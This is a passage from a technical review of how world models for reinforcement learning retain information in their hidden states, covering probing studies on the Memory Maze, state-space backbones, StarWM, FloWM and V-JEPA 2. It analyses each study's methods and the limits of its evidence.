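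Gregor and colleagues also compared kinds of memory. The best maps came from an LSTM with a Kanerva memory, which merges new information into what it already holds. An LSTM with a memory that stores every past vector in its own slot did worse. They think the information was probably in that memory but hard to extract.

In a larger and more natural landscape, they decoded only an approximate map from an LSTM agent, and places the agent had not seen for a while gradually faded from the map. They did not report how fast the places faded.

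### The Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) turned this approach into a public benchmark. Each episode takes place in a new random maze with three to six coloured objects. The border of the agent's image shows the colour of the object to find next. The agent earns one point for touching that object, and the environment then picks another target. Only the agent moves, so an agent that remembers the maze can take the shortest path to each target, while one without memory has to search every time.

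The mazes come in four sizes, from 9×9 to 15×15 cells, with episodes of 1,000 to 4,000 steps at four steps per second. Unlike DeepMind Lab, an older collection of 3D tasks, they have no skyline to show the agent where it is, so it has to keep track of its location from its own movements and what it sees.

For the probing tests, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each in 9×9 mazes and another 30,000 in 15×15 mazes. A scripted agent walked to randomly chosen points, with some noise in its actions. For each maze size, they trained each world model on 29,000 trajectories and scored it on the remaining 1,000, so the test mazes were not in the training data.

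The probe has four hidden layers of 1,024 units. In the Walls task, it predicts whether each cell of the maze contains a wall. In the Objects task, it predicts where each object lies relative to the agent. The probe also receives the agent's true position and orientation. Without them, it could not convert a map drawn relative to the agent's starting point into fixed coordinates, because the model cannot determine where in the maze the agent started. The scores therefore measure whether the state contains the layout, but not whether it contains the agent's location.

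Pasukonis and colleagues average the score over the second half of each trajectory. During the first half, the agent is still exploring and cannot remember corridors it has not yet entered.

The main model was the RSSM from DreamerV2, with 2,048 units in $h_t$. The probe received $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, so its scores don't separate their contributions. One version of the model started every 48-step training segment from an empty state. The other replayed each trajectory in order and carried the state from one segment to the next. Gradients stopped at the segment boundary in both versions, but Pasukonis and colleagues call only the second truncated backpropagation through time. During testing, both ran through all 1,000 steps without a reset.

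| | Walls 9×9 | Walls 15×15 | Objects 9×9 | Objects 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| No memory (current image only) | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM, state reset in training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| GRU on separately trained image codes, state carried | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| RSSM, state carried in training | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
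| Supervised network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The Walls columns give the share of cells that the probe predicts correctly, and the Objects columns give the mean squared error, where lower is better. The constant guess scores about 80% on walls because few cells differ between mazes. In a 9×9 maze, the probe on the best RSSM got about 5 of the 81 cells wrong, compared with 13 for the current image alone and 16 for the constant guess.

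The probe results are good evidence of memory. The carried-state RSSM closed 63% of the gap between the no-memory baseline and the supervised network, which was trained directly on the probe's task. The version with resets closed 31%.

In 15×15 mazes, the memory for walls nearly disappeared. The best RSSM got about 44 of the 225 cells wrong, compared with 48 for predictions from the current image alone and 26 for the supervised network. Lack of space in the state can't explain this, because a complete layout takes at most 225 bits, far less than 2,048 units can hold. The images also contained much more information about the layout than the RSSM's state did, since the supervised network got 88.5% of the cells right. That network's map was still well short of perfect, either because the agent had not seen the whole maze by then or because the network also failed to retain what it had seen.

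The RSSM remembered objects better than walls in the large mazes, where the carried-state version closed 48% of the gap for objects and only 18% for walls. This may be because a brightly coloured object changes the image more than an ordinary wall does, so it has more effect on the reconstruction loss. The agent also has only six objects to remember, compared with 225 cells.

Pasukonis and colleagues don't give the unit of the object errors, but their size suggests squared distances in cells. The average squared distance between two random points is 27 in a square 9 cells wide and 75 in one 15 cells wide, both slightly more than the errors of the constant guess. If the errors are squared distances, the best RSSM typically misplaced an object by about 2.5 cells in the small maze and 5.8 in the large one. Rooms in the large maze are three cells wide, so predictions that far off are of little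 use for finding an object.

These scores average over all walls and objects, including those the agent saw a moment ago, so they don't show how long a memory lasts. The scripted agent often walked in loops and returned to places it had already seen, and the errors stayed level from step 500 to step 1,000. A state that forgot each room after 200 steps could still produce a steady score if the agent came back every 150. Grouping the cells by the time since they were last in view would distinguish lasting memory from frequent revisits.

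### Did the probe do the work?

A four-layer probe may be powerful enough to compute the answer itself rather than read it from the hidden state. In one of two checks for this on the 9×9 walls, Pasukonis and colleagues varied the number of layers in the probe. Accuracy rose up to four layers, and further layers added little. If the probe were gradually reconstructing the maze from raw traces of the images, one might expect deeper probes to keep improving.

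They also fitted the four-layer probe to an RSSM with random weights. The probe scored only slightly above the 80.8% achieved by a constant guess, so the map in the trained state depends on training. The test is less informative about the recurrent part alone, because the image encoder was also untrained and may have passed little of each image into the state.

A linear probe did poorly, but this doesn't show that the state stores the map in a tangled form. The state may store walls relative to the agent, and a linear probe can't convert those positions to the maze's frame of reference. A linear probe for walls relative to the agent would be a fairer test.

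### From memory to score

Pasukonis and colleagues also trained complete agents for 100 million steps on each maze size. They compared DreamerV2 with IMPALA, which has an LSTM but no world model, and with one human player, who played ten recorded episodes per size after some practice. A planner with access to the full map provided an upper limit.

| Points per episode | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
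|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, state reset in training | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, state carried, plus location loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

The agents' scores follow the same pattern as the probe results. Dreamer came close to the limit in the smallest maze, where the probes found a good map, and collected almost nothing in the largest, where they found hardly any map. The human scored slowly at first and then faster as each episode went on, which suggests that the task rewards memory.

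For the last row, Pasukonis and colleagues changed what the state retains by training the RSSM, as well as the probe, on the probe's error in predicting object locations. The agent's score rose by 42% in the 11×11 maze, by 74% in the 13×13 maze, and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest. They conclude that memory was the bottleneck. This is stronger evidence than the matching pattern, because the rest of the agent stayed the same. But the extra loss also taught the model to judge where a visible object lies, so some of the gain may come from better perception.

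Even with this help, Dreamer scored lower than IMPALA in the largest maze. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that IMPALA's LSTM needs to keep only information that helps it score, while a world model is trained to retain everything it sees and so reaches its memory capacity sooner. Their experiments don't test this, but it would fit the findings of Lambrechts and colleagues, whose value-learning networks gradually lost information about irrelevant variables.

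### A failed search for place and time

In *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, a project for a University of Tokyo course, Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa looked for similar information in DreamerV3 and found almost none. They used Crafter, a 2D survival game with a large map, and fitted linear and nonlinear probes to 9,712 recorded states to predict the player's coordinates and the time elapsed in the episode.

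| $R^2$ on test data | $h_t$ | $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.005 to 0.000 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Elapsed time | −0.005 to 0.000 | −0.026 to 0.006 |

These results are more likely to come from a flaw in the method than from DreamerV3's hidden state holding no trace of where the player is. Nonaka and colleagues passed randomly sampled images through the model, not whole episodes in order. If they reset the model before each image, $h_t$ was the same every time because the image had not yet reached it, and a probe on a constant input scores zero or slightly below on test data. If they fed in the images one after another without resets, $h_t$ summarised a sequence that did not occur in any episode.

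On either reading, $z_t$ scored higher only because it contains the current image, which gives some information about the player's position. Nonaka and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear probe improved the scores for $h_t$ and that the hidden state may therefore encode position nonlinearly, but in their tables the nonlinear probe's scores for position were slightly lower. They also split the data at random instead of by episode, but this tends to inflate scores, so it can't explain the zeros. The study shows how easily a probing experiment can erase the memory it is meant to measure, but it provides little evidence about DreamerV3.

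### Carrying the state and training on longer segments

Carrying the state between training segments is the only change that the Memory Maze probes directly support as a way to lengthen memory. It raised wall accuracy by 5 points in the small mazes and by half a point in the large ones.

As with DreamerV3's saved states, carrying the state doesn't let error signals reach further back. But a model that always starts from an empty state never has information older than 48 steps in its state during training, so when it runs for 1,000 steps, its state is unlike any it has learned to handle. A carried state already contains older information, and the loss can train the model to keep that information a little longer and to use it.

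The GRU on separately trained image codes also carried its state, but it scored 90.0% on the small mazes, against 94.0% for the RSSM. Pasukonis and colleagues attribute the difference to the RSSM's sampled stochastic state. The two models also differ in their training loss and in whether the image encoder is trained together with the recurrent network, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

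Longer segments, in contrast, let error signals reach further back. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of segment length in Recall to Imagine (R2I), a version of DreamerV3 with a different recurrent network. In one task, the first observation determines which action the agent has to take at the end of the episode. Agents trained on 64-step segments failed completely once episodes were longer than 64 steps, while those trained on 256-step segments kept succeeding in longer episodes. In the Memory Maze, the score rose with every increase in segment length from 64 to 128, 256 and 1,024 steps.

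Only the segment length changed, so the sharp failure at 64 steps supports the view that a model mostly learns to remember over the spans on which it trains. It also makes DreamerV3's 64-step segments look like a serious limit. However, the evidence comes from scores, and a short segment can also lower scores by preventing an agent from learning which action the first observation calls for.

Samsami and colleagues go further and say it is crucial that each segment contain the entire episode. Their Memory Maze results don't quite support this. R2I's segments had 1,024 steps and episodes in the three larger mazes last 2,000 to 4,000, yet R2I outscored the human player in two of those mazes.

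### State-space backbones

A GRU has to process a segment one step at a time, which makes long segments slow to train on. A structured state-space model avoids this by making the recurrence linear:

$$
s_t = \bar A\, s_{t-1} + \bar B\, v_t, \qquad y_t = \bar C\, s_t + \bar D\, v_t
$$

Here $v_t$ is the input, $s_t$ is the state that the layer carries forward and $y_t$ is its output. Since there is no nonlinear function between steps, the layer can compute the states for a whole sequence in parallel. Each block applies its nonlinear layers only after the recurrence, and the model stacks several blocks. In S4, the best-known version, $\bar A$ starts from matrices designed to preserve the history of the input, so the network has a long memory before training begins. The matrices don't depend on the input, so a single layer can't protect old content the way a GRU does when it closes its gates.

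In *Facing off World Model Backbones*, Deng, Park and Ahn (2023) built S4WM, a world model based on S4, and compared it with a transformer and with an RSSM that carried its state. They modified the Memory Maze to have two, four or ten rooms. A scripted agent first walked through every room while the model received the images. The agent then walked through the rooms again in the same order, and the model had to predict the images from the actions alone.

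| Error in predicted images | Two rooms | Four rooms | Ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps observed, then predicted | 301, 200 | 501, 500 | 1,101, 900 |
| RSSM, state carried | 62.2 | 219.4 | 323.1 |
| Transformer | 62.9 | 224.4 | 360.4 |
| S4WM | 27.3 | 44.0 | 224.4 |

All three models reproduced images they were currently receiving almost perfectly, with errors of 2.6 or less, so the differences between them come from memory or prediction. With four rooms, all of them got the general layout right, but the RSSM and the transformer often gave walls and objects the wrong colours and misplaced objects, with large errors within the first 50 steps. S4WM made only small mistakes in object positions. With ten rooms, S4WM had large errors too.

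Image errors don't show whether a model has forgotten a room or lost track of where it is, since either produces the wrong picture. Deng and colleagues separated these better in a second experiment, set in a simple 2D world. The agent passes a coloured square, walks along a hallway full of distracting colours and ends at one of two other squares, earning a reward if the colours match. They tested the models' reward predictions both in open loop and with all the images available. S4WM predicted the reward correctly every time. The RSSM was right about half the time, no better than guessing, even when it received every image. Losing track of its position in imagination can't explain that failure, so it had either lost the colour or never learned to connect it with the reward.

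A third test required the models to update what they remembered. The agent looked at a set of keys and locked doors, then picked up keys and used them. Each key opened only one door. With seven keys, S4WM's image error was 0.10, compared with 6.28 for the RSSM and 9.24 for the transformer, so S4WM could update old information as well as retain it.

Deng and colleagues also moved the agent to a random earlier moment of the episode and had the models predict what had followed. With two rooms, the transformer outperformed S4WM on this test, perhaps because it can compare the new images directly with old ones. They had limited the transformer to a cache of 128 steps to match S4WM's speed and memory use, so a larger cache might have changed the results. S4WM also received error signals from whole sequences, while the RSSM received them only from short segments. S4WM's advantage over the RSSM could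 therefore come from its state-space layers, from the longer training spans they make practical, or from both.

R2I uses state-space layers in a complete agent. After up to 400 million steps, it scored 33.6, 52.0, 58.1 and 40.9 points in the four sizes of the Memory Maze, from smallest to largest. It outscored the human in the first three sizes and on average, but reached 60% of the human's score in the largest. Samsami and colleagues describe these results as superhuman. R2I's score in the largest maze was more than seven times that of the earlier Dreamer, though R2I trained for up to four times as many steps.

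Their other experiments show where R2I keeps its memory. A GRU passes the same $h_t$ to the rest of the model and to its own next step. In R2I, the other networks receive the layers' output $y_t$, while separate states $s_t$ carry the memory forward. A policy that received $y_t$ without $s_t$ did worse in the Memory Maze, and its score fell as training went on. This disadvantage disappeared when Samsami and colleagues also trained the model to predict object locations from $y_t$. The locations were probably already in $s_t$, and the extra loss made them available in the output. Probes of a state-space model should therefore cover the states it carries forward as well as its output.

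A smaller change to DreamerV3 itself also helped. Samsami and colleagues removed $h_t$ from the encoder's input, so that $z_t$ depended only on the current image. The agent's score in the Memory Maze rose, while its scores on standard tasks stayed the same. They describe the change as a bias that favours memory but don't explain why it works.

### Memory outside the hidden state

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports higher scores than these. The method keeps training the world model while the agent explores a new maze, so the weights store part of what the agent learns. With 100 million training steps, R2I scored 60.1 points in the 13×13 maze and 42.0 in the 15×15 maze. Learning during the test raised these scores to 63.0 and 54.1, which the paper presents as a new state of the art. The score in the 15×15 maze, the largest, is still only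 80% of the human's 67.7.

The gain was four times as large in the biggest maze, as one would expect if R2I's recurrent state could not retain enough of the maze. But extra training might also improve the model's predictions in other ways, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. The figures without learning during the test are more relevant to what a hidden state remembers.

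*On Memory* (December 2025) compares several ways of adding memory to a non-recurrent world model, a vision transformer that receives only nine frames at a time. The model first processes a short walk through a two-room maze, which fills the added memory. It then gets the opening frames again and has to predict the rest of the walk in open loop. The memory is either a cache of earlier frames' codes, the compressed state of a state-space model, or a set of weights that change during the walk. The study combines each type with five ways of feeding the memory back into the transformer.

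| Ten predicted steps | Image error | Error in the model's codes |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 0.0376 | 1.37 |
| Cache, placed before the current frames | 0.0109 | 0.80 |
| State-space memory, placed before the current frames | 0.0307 | 1.37 |
| Best result from changing weights | 0.0351 | 1.19 |

The cache reduced the image error by 71%, and the compressed state reduced it by 18%. The paper calls the two comparable, which seems to overstate how well the compressed state did. The cache also had an easy task, because it contained uncompressed codes of the same frames the model had to predict. It grows with every frame it stores, whereas a recurrent state stays the same size.

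Only five of the fifteen combinations had a lower image error than the model without added memory. How the transformer received the memory mattered about as much as the kind of memory, and with the same state-space memory, the image error ranged from 0.031 to 0.060. A model can therefore have the right information available and still fail to use it, even over ten steps, though ten steps is too few to learn much about long memory.

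Testing a model on a walk it has already watched also doesn't show whether it has formed a map or can only replay a sequence. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025) addresses this with two tasks on 2,000-step trajectories from the Memory Maze. The model has to predict what the agent sees as it retraces its steps to the start in the first task, and as it continues along a new path in the second. A model could do fairly well on the first task by replaying old frames backwards. The second is a better test of whether it has a map, because the agent may reach familiar places from new directions.

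### When a better score is not a better memory

The training objective may matter as much as the backbone. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* reports that NE-Dreamer scored far higher than all its competitors on four memory and navigation tasks from DeepMind Lab. The paper attributes this to representations that stay stable over long horizons, but its evidence for that stability is the scores themselves, which better exploration or faster learning could also raise.

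Other results show that better memory or prediction does not always bring more reward. In DeepMind Lab, Gregor and colleagues found that longer overshoot gave better maps but no more reward. They suspected that landmarks on the horizon let the agent find its way without a map. When Samsami and colleagues removed $h_t$ from DreamerV3's encoder, the agent earned more reward in the Memory Maze even though its world model reconstructed images less accurately.

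*Remember Where You Walk* (2026) studied a robot controller rather than a world model, but it shows that robots can cover similar shares of a maze and still differ in how much of it they remember. Simulated legged robots with different kinds of memory explored mazes, and all of them covered between 65% and 83% of the area. A network then reconstructed the maze from each robot's memory. For the robot with a dedicated spatial memory, the reconstruction error fell from 0.33 to 0.1 over an episode. The reconstructions from the other robots contained only a few nearby walls or walls that did not exist.

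## What survives when observations stop?

The models in the Memory Maze received a new image at every step, so a corridor that had faded from the hidden state could be stored again whenever the agent walked past it. A model run open loop receives only actions and no images, so anything its state still contains about the ball after twenty imagined steps must have persisted through twenty updates. In this sense, open loop is the strictest test of memory, although it is easier in another way because no new images displace the old content.

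The test is also hard because the model feeds its own predictions back into its state, using samples from the prior in place of codes for real images. Suppose the prior gives the ball's true colour a probability of 0.99 at every step, each sampled colour replaces the stored one, and nothing corrects a wrong sample. The right colour then survives 15 steps with probability 0.86 and 50 steps with probability 0.61. This kind of memory switches abruptly instead of fading, and may switch at different times in different runs from the same starting state. But feedback can also help, because each correct sample writes the colour into the state again.

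### How to probe an imagined state

The procedure extends the one for ordinary lagged probes:

1. Run the frozen model with observations on a held-out episode up to step $t$.
2. Fix the next $K$ actions in advance, run the model on them with codes sampled from the prior, and save the state after each imagined step $k$.
3. Run the simulator from the same point with the same actions to obtain the true values.
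4. Score a probe separately for each $k$, averaging over several imagined runs.

A researcher can train the probe to predict either $q_t$, the value when observations stopped, or $q_{t+k}$, the present value. The first target tests only retention, while the second also requires the model to predict how the world has changed since. The ball's colour doesn't change, so the two targets are the same. For a rolling ball's position, a low score on $q_{t+k}$ can mean either that the model lost the position or that it retained the position but predicted the motion wrongly.

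A probe fitted on states with observations can be reused on imagined states to test whether they keep the same code, as in cross-temporal decoding. Fitting a new probe for each $k$ tests only whether the information is still readable. A probe that receives only the actions taken since step $t$ is a suitable no-memory baseline. If the world is random, even an ideal belief becomes less certain without observations, so the probe's score should be compared with the score that belief would achieve.

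### Fifteen imagined steps

In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) probed imagined states in a small test world called NoisyShape. Each image shows one shape on a random video frame. Two of the four actions move the shape's colour forwards or backwards through a cycle of four colours. The other two change its form and size through a cycle of twelve combinations (four shapes in three sizes). The shape's position is random at every step, and the reward is noise.

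The probes were small nonlinear networks that received $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. Zhang and colleagues let each model imagine 15 random actions and worked out the true colour, shape and size from the starting values and the actions. They compared DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer with their own model, StarWM:

| Probe accuracy | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| DreamerV3, image received | 99.9% | 69.4% | 98.9% |
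| DreamerV3, 15 imagined steps later | 99.7% | 29.0% | 87.5% |
| R2-Dreamer, image received | 99.4% | 37.9% | 74.5% |
| R2-Dreamer, 15 imagined steps later | 71.4% | 25.4% | 33.3% |
| StarWM, image received | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| StarWM, 15 imagined steps later | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

DreamerV3's state lost almost all information about the shape, with accuracy falling from 44 points above chance to 4. It retained the colour, although predicting colour, like predicting shape, requires a starting value and a running count of actions. DreamerV3 can therefore keep such a count without observations, and its difficulty is specific to shape, which it encoded poorly even with the image available.

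StarWM has the same recurrent dynamics as DreamerV3 but a different encoder and decoder. An attention module learns to select the parts of the image that depend on the agent's actions or stay consistent over time, and passes only those to the RSSM. A separate network reconstructs the background and is not used in imagination. StarWM's scores show that an RSSM with only 512 units in $h_t$ can retain the shape through 15 imagined steps. DreamerV3 therefore probably loses the shape because of what it is trained to encode in the state, not because the recurrence is unable to retain it.

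The position probe supports this explanation. The shape's position is random, so it doesn't help predict the next image. DreamerV3's state still contained it precisely, with a mean squared error of 0.006 compared with 0.071 for a constant guess, whereas StarWM's state had discarded nearly all of it (0.066). A score after 15 steps would be meaningless here because the new position is unrelated to the old one. In a variant where the shape moves in a straight line and bounces off the edges, Zhang and colleagues report that StarWM retained the position through 15 imagined steps.

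Zhang and colleagues appear to have reused probes fitted on hidden states computed with observations, so part of the information loss they measured in DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer could be a change in how the states encode the information.

StarWM's selection can also discard things worth remembering. In another variant, a second object kept its colour and position for the whole episode whatever the agent did, like a ball that the agent has not yet touched. A probe recovered its position with an $R^2$ of 0.80 when the background frames were random, but only 0.13 when they formed a continuous video. The video is also consistent over time, so it drew the attention module away from the object.

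### Objects that change colour and states that drift

Earlier evidence of such losses comes from decoded images. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022) used a game in which an agent sees only part of an arena and pushes coloured shapes into a goal. They gave each trained model 15 frames, then had it generate five predictions of the next 35 using the same actions. In DreamerV2's predictions, shapes became distorted and some objects changed colour. In the paper's example, the colour changes towards the end of the run.

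Their alternative replaces the GRU's gradual update gate with one that is either open or shut, so at each step it either overwrites an entry of the state or copies it exactly. A training penalty pushes the share of entries overwritten per step towards a set value, which was 30% in this game. If entries were overwritten at random, each would have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting twenty steps. Long memory in this design therefore depends on gates that keep particular entries unchanged, or on the model writing the information it needs into the state again.

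Jain and colleagues found that the colours and positions of objects lasted better in their models. They judged this by looking at the frames, without a probe or a score, so the decoder may have caused some of the errors. The result does not conflict with DreamerV3's 99.7% for colour, because the game has five objects, the imagined runs were more than twice as long, and DreamerV2 is an older model.

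An imagined state can also drift as a whole. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained RSSMs on four control tasks and followed imagined runs of 50 steps. To find unusual starting states, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and looked for states where the five disagreed. Runs that began in such states moved towards the paths that ordinary runs follow. By contrast, a model that predicts joint positions and velocities directly became unstable when it started from unusual states.

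This evidence is visual, from a two-dimensional projection of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. Convergence alone does not prove an error, because a good policy also steers a real robot back to its usual gait. But Berger and colleagues also report that the five networks disagreed less as the imagined runs moved away from the true physical state, and that predicted rewards could be too high when the familiar region was rewarding.

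If this drift is common, unusual facts are especially at risk. Suppose the ball was nearly always on the floor during training and is now on a shelf. After fifty imagined steps, the model might produce a convincing picture of a ball on the floor, with no sign of uncertainty. A probe score averaged over typical episodes would hardly change because of this mistake, so it makes sense to score unusual starting states separately.

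### A map that moves by itself

The longest blind test here concerns FloWM, a recurrent world model with a very different hidden state. Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, designed it for worlds in which objects keep moving while out of view. Its state is a top-down map centred on the agent, stored in several copies. Each copy is tied to a velocity $\nu$ and updated by

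$$
h_{t+1}(\nu) = T_{a_t}^{-1}\, \psi_1(\nu) \cdot U\big[h_t(\nu);\ E[x_t, h_t]\big]
$$

The encoder $E$ processes the image, and $U$ writes the result into the map. Then $\psi_1(\nu)$ shifts each copy of the map by one step at its own velocity, and $T_{a_t}^{-1}$ compensates for the agent's movement. A block that slides to the right should be stored in the copy that moves to the right, which carries it along without further observations.

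McMillen and Yilmaz tested the released FloWM model in October 2026 (*Grid or Nodes?*, 2026). The model has five copies of a map with 33 × 33 cells and 256 features per cell. One copy stays still, and the other four move one cell per step, each in a different direction. In the test world, six blocks of different colours slide across a room at one cell per step and bounce off the walls. The agent's camera covers 60 degrees. FloWM receives images and the agent's actions for 70 steps, then only the actions for another 70. At every step without images, a probe predicts the exact cell of each block. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

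For comparison, McMillen and Yilmaz built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and updates them with a Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs each measurement against a prediction according to their uncertainties. The tracker has oracle inputs, meaning that the simulator supplies information FloWM has to learn from pixels, including the outline of each visible block, its position to within about a pixel, and the location of the walls. At the end, the simulator also provides the correct match between tracks and blocks. Because it relies on this information, the tracker serves as a reference point rather than a complete alternative to FloWM.

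| Blocks placed in the right cell | Would be in view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| FloWM, convolutional probe | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| FloWM, single-cell probe | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Tracker | 90.9% | 90.8% |

With the convolutional probe, FloWM's accuracy for out-of-view blocks was 96% two to four steps after the last sighting, 89–90% from 10 to 99 steps, and 82% beyond that. This decline is gradual, although blocks that go unseen for a long time are not a random sample. The tracker's accuracy fell further, from 97% to 72%, partly because a single sighting provides a position but no velocity. At the longest gaps, the tracker located almost none of the blocks seen only once, while FloWM located 30%. FloWM seems to infer a block's direction from one image, but McMillen and Yilmaz could not identify the cue.

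### Why the two probes disagree

The single-cell probe applies one linear function, with 1,282 parameters, to each cell separately, so it can find a block only if the block is linearly decodable from its own cell. The convolutional probe takes the whole map as input and has about 7 million parameters for each colour, more than half as many as FloWM.

Both probes received only the map and were scored on new videos. A block's exact cell is almost impossible to guess, so the convolutional probe's 89% is good evidence that the map still holds information about most hidden blocks. The probes' scores differ because of the form this information takes. A linear function can read 66% of the blocks directly from their own cells. The positions of about another 23% can be worked out from the map but not read directly from their own cells. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the convolutional probe computes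 part of the answer.

The two probes differ in both reach and power, so we cannot tell from their scores whether the remaining blocks have spread into neighbouring cells or are encoded in a more complicated way in their own. The tracker's lead out of view also depends on the probe, at 2 points with one and 25 with the other. McMillen and Yilmaz do not count the 2 points as a win, because they had to rebuild the convolutional probe and their version scored 90% overall, while FloWM's paper reports 96%.

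### A higher score without a new image

During the blind phase, the agent receives no observations of any block, whether in front of it or behind it, but the convolutional probe still scored 8 points higher for blocks that the camera would have covered. The gap was still 7.5 points when McMillen and Yilmaz compared blocks with equal times since the last sighting, so more recent sightings do not explain it. The tracker showed no such gap.

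The likely cause is a step called write-back. At each blind step, FloWM renders the image it predicts and writes it into the map as if the camera had taken it. This changes only the cells in view. When a block entered the field of view during the blind phase, the probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%, while the tracker's stayed at 90.5%.

Write-back cannot add information about the blocks, because the rendered image comes from the map itself. But it can make existing information easier to read, just as computation can raise V-information. The single-cell probe's scores fit this account, since they differ much more between the two groups (96% and 66%). McMillen and Yilmaz tried to confirm the cause by reading the map just before each write, but they had trained their probe only on maps read after a write, so the test was inconclusive. They recommend comparing memories on out-of-view blocks,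 where rendering plays no direct part.

### Motion that the memory cannot carry

McMillen and Yilmaz also gave blocks random velocities of up to two cells per step along each axis. Most of these velocities are not among the five built into FloWM.

| Out of view | Built-in velocities | Diagonal, one cell per axis | Two cells per step on some axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
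| FloWM, fine-tuned on the new motions | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tracker with its original speeds (0 and 1) | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker with a speed of 2 added | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The tracker needs a list of allowed speeds because small velocity errors add up over time. To stay within half a cell for 70 steps, it must estimate velocity to within about 0.007 cells per step, so it rounds its estimate along each axis to the nearest allowed speed. Without rounding, it located only 47% of out-of-view blocks even in the original world. But for the fast blocks, rounding to a list that lacked their speed was worse than not rounding. Both memories depend on assumptions about motion. Adding one speed to the tracker's list solved the problem, while FloWM would need 25 copies of its map instead of five to cover the new velocities.

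The squared error of the released FloWM model's predicted images was 23 times higher with the new motions, so the probe alone does not explain FloWM's low scores. Fine-tuning halved the error, but still only 11% of diagonal blocks were in the right cell. The evidence about retraining is weaker, because each setting had a single training run and McMillen and Yilmaz did not match the released model's accuracy when they retrained FloWM on the original motions.

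The scores also don't prove that FloWM forgot these blocks, because the probe's target was each block's present cell, $q_{t+k}$. A map that moved a diagonal block in the wrong direction might still have contained enough information to recover where the block was last seen.

### V-JEPA 2: a contrast without recurrence

V-JEPA 2 predicts missing parts of a video without a recurrent state. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a clip into vectors, and its predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden parts. Both are transformers, so the predictor can use information from any visible frame.

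Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested what the predictor retains of a hidden object by comparing two worlds. They rendered pairs of clips that are identical until a certain moment. After it, a moving ball continues along its path in one clip and vanishes in the other. They hid the strip around the path from that moment on, left the rest of each frame visible, and compared the predicted vectors $\hat y$ with the encoder's vectors for the two complete clips:

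$$
e = \frac{\lVert \hat y - y_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat y - y_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert y_{\text{present}} - y_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}
$$

A positive $e$ means that the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. V-JEPA 2 divides time into slots of 0.27 seconds. For the ViT-H model size, $e$ was positive in 92% of 60 scenes in the first slot and in none in the second. The other two sizes also fell far below 50% by the second slot. A control in which no ball ever appeared gave 30% and 0% for ViT-H, so memory does not explain all of the 92%.

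The average $e$ fell only from +0.014 to −0.030, but that was enough to reverse the decision in nearly every scene. In the control without a ball, $e$ was −0.094 in the second slot. The predictions remained distinguishable from that control until the end of the test, 3.5 seconds after the ball disappeared. A trace of the ball therefore survived, although it was too weak to decide the comparison.

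The missing information was available to the predictor, since a linear probe on the encoder's vectors detected the ball perfectly. In another set of clips, a box closed over the ball and moved away, and the vectors for the box still revealed its contents with 91–100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. When the box later opened, the same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after longer delays. A new probe fitted on the predictor's output could still detect whether a ball had gone into the box, so, as with FloWM's map, some information was present in a form that the simpler test could not detect.

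Training changed what the predictor retained. V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in regions that stay hidden for a whole clip. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor further with a mixture that included regions visible at first and then hidden for the rest of the clip. The predictor then retained a moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one until the end of the test, but it mostly placed the moving ball where it had last been visible.

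After further training of the encoder and predictor with the original kind of mask, information about a moving ball lasted 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but information about a stationary one was still mostly lost. The type of mask therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The training videos and other details of the method also changed, and Xie and Alanwar did not separate the effects of these changes.

After another 3,000 training steps on synthetic boxes, the predictor predicted that the ball was inside the box in every scene except those where the ball had never been in it. The extra training also made the predictor slow to respond to contrary evidence. When the final frames showed that a ball hidden without a box had vanished, the retrained predictor still rated the ball as more likely present than absent for more than a second of the hidden period.

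### How far these results can be compared

In all the probed models, what survived depended strongly on what training or design favoured. DreamerV3 encoded a useless position precisely and lost the shape, FloWM carried blocks only at velocities it was built for, and V-JEPA 2's treatment of a hidden ball changed with its training. The number of steps without observations is therefore a poor summary of how good a memory is. The conditions during those steps also differed:

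| Model | Length of the test | What enters during the test |
|---|---|---|
| StarWM, DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer | 15 steps | Actions and the model's own sampled codes |
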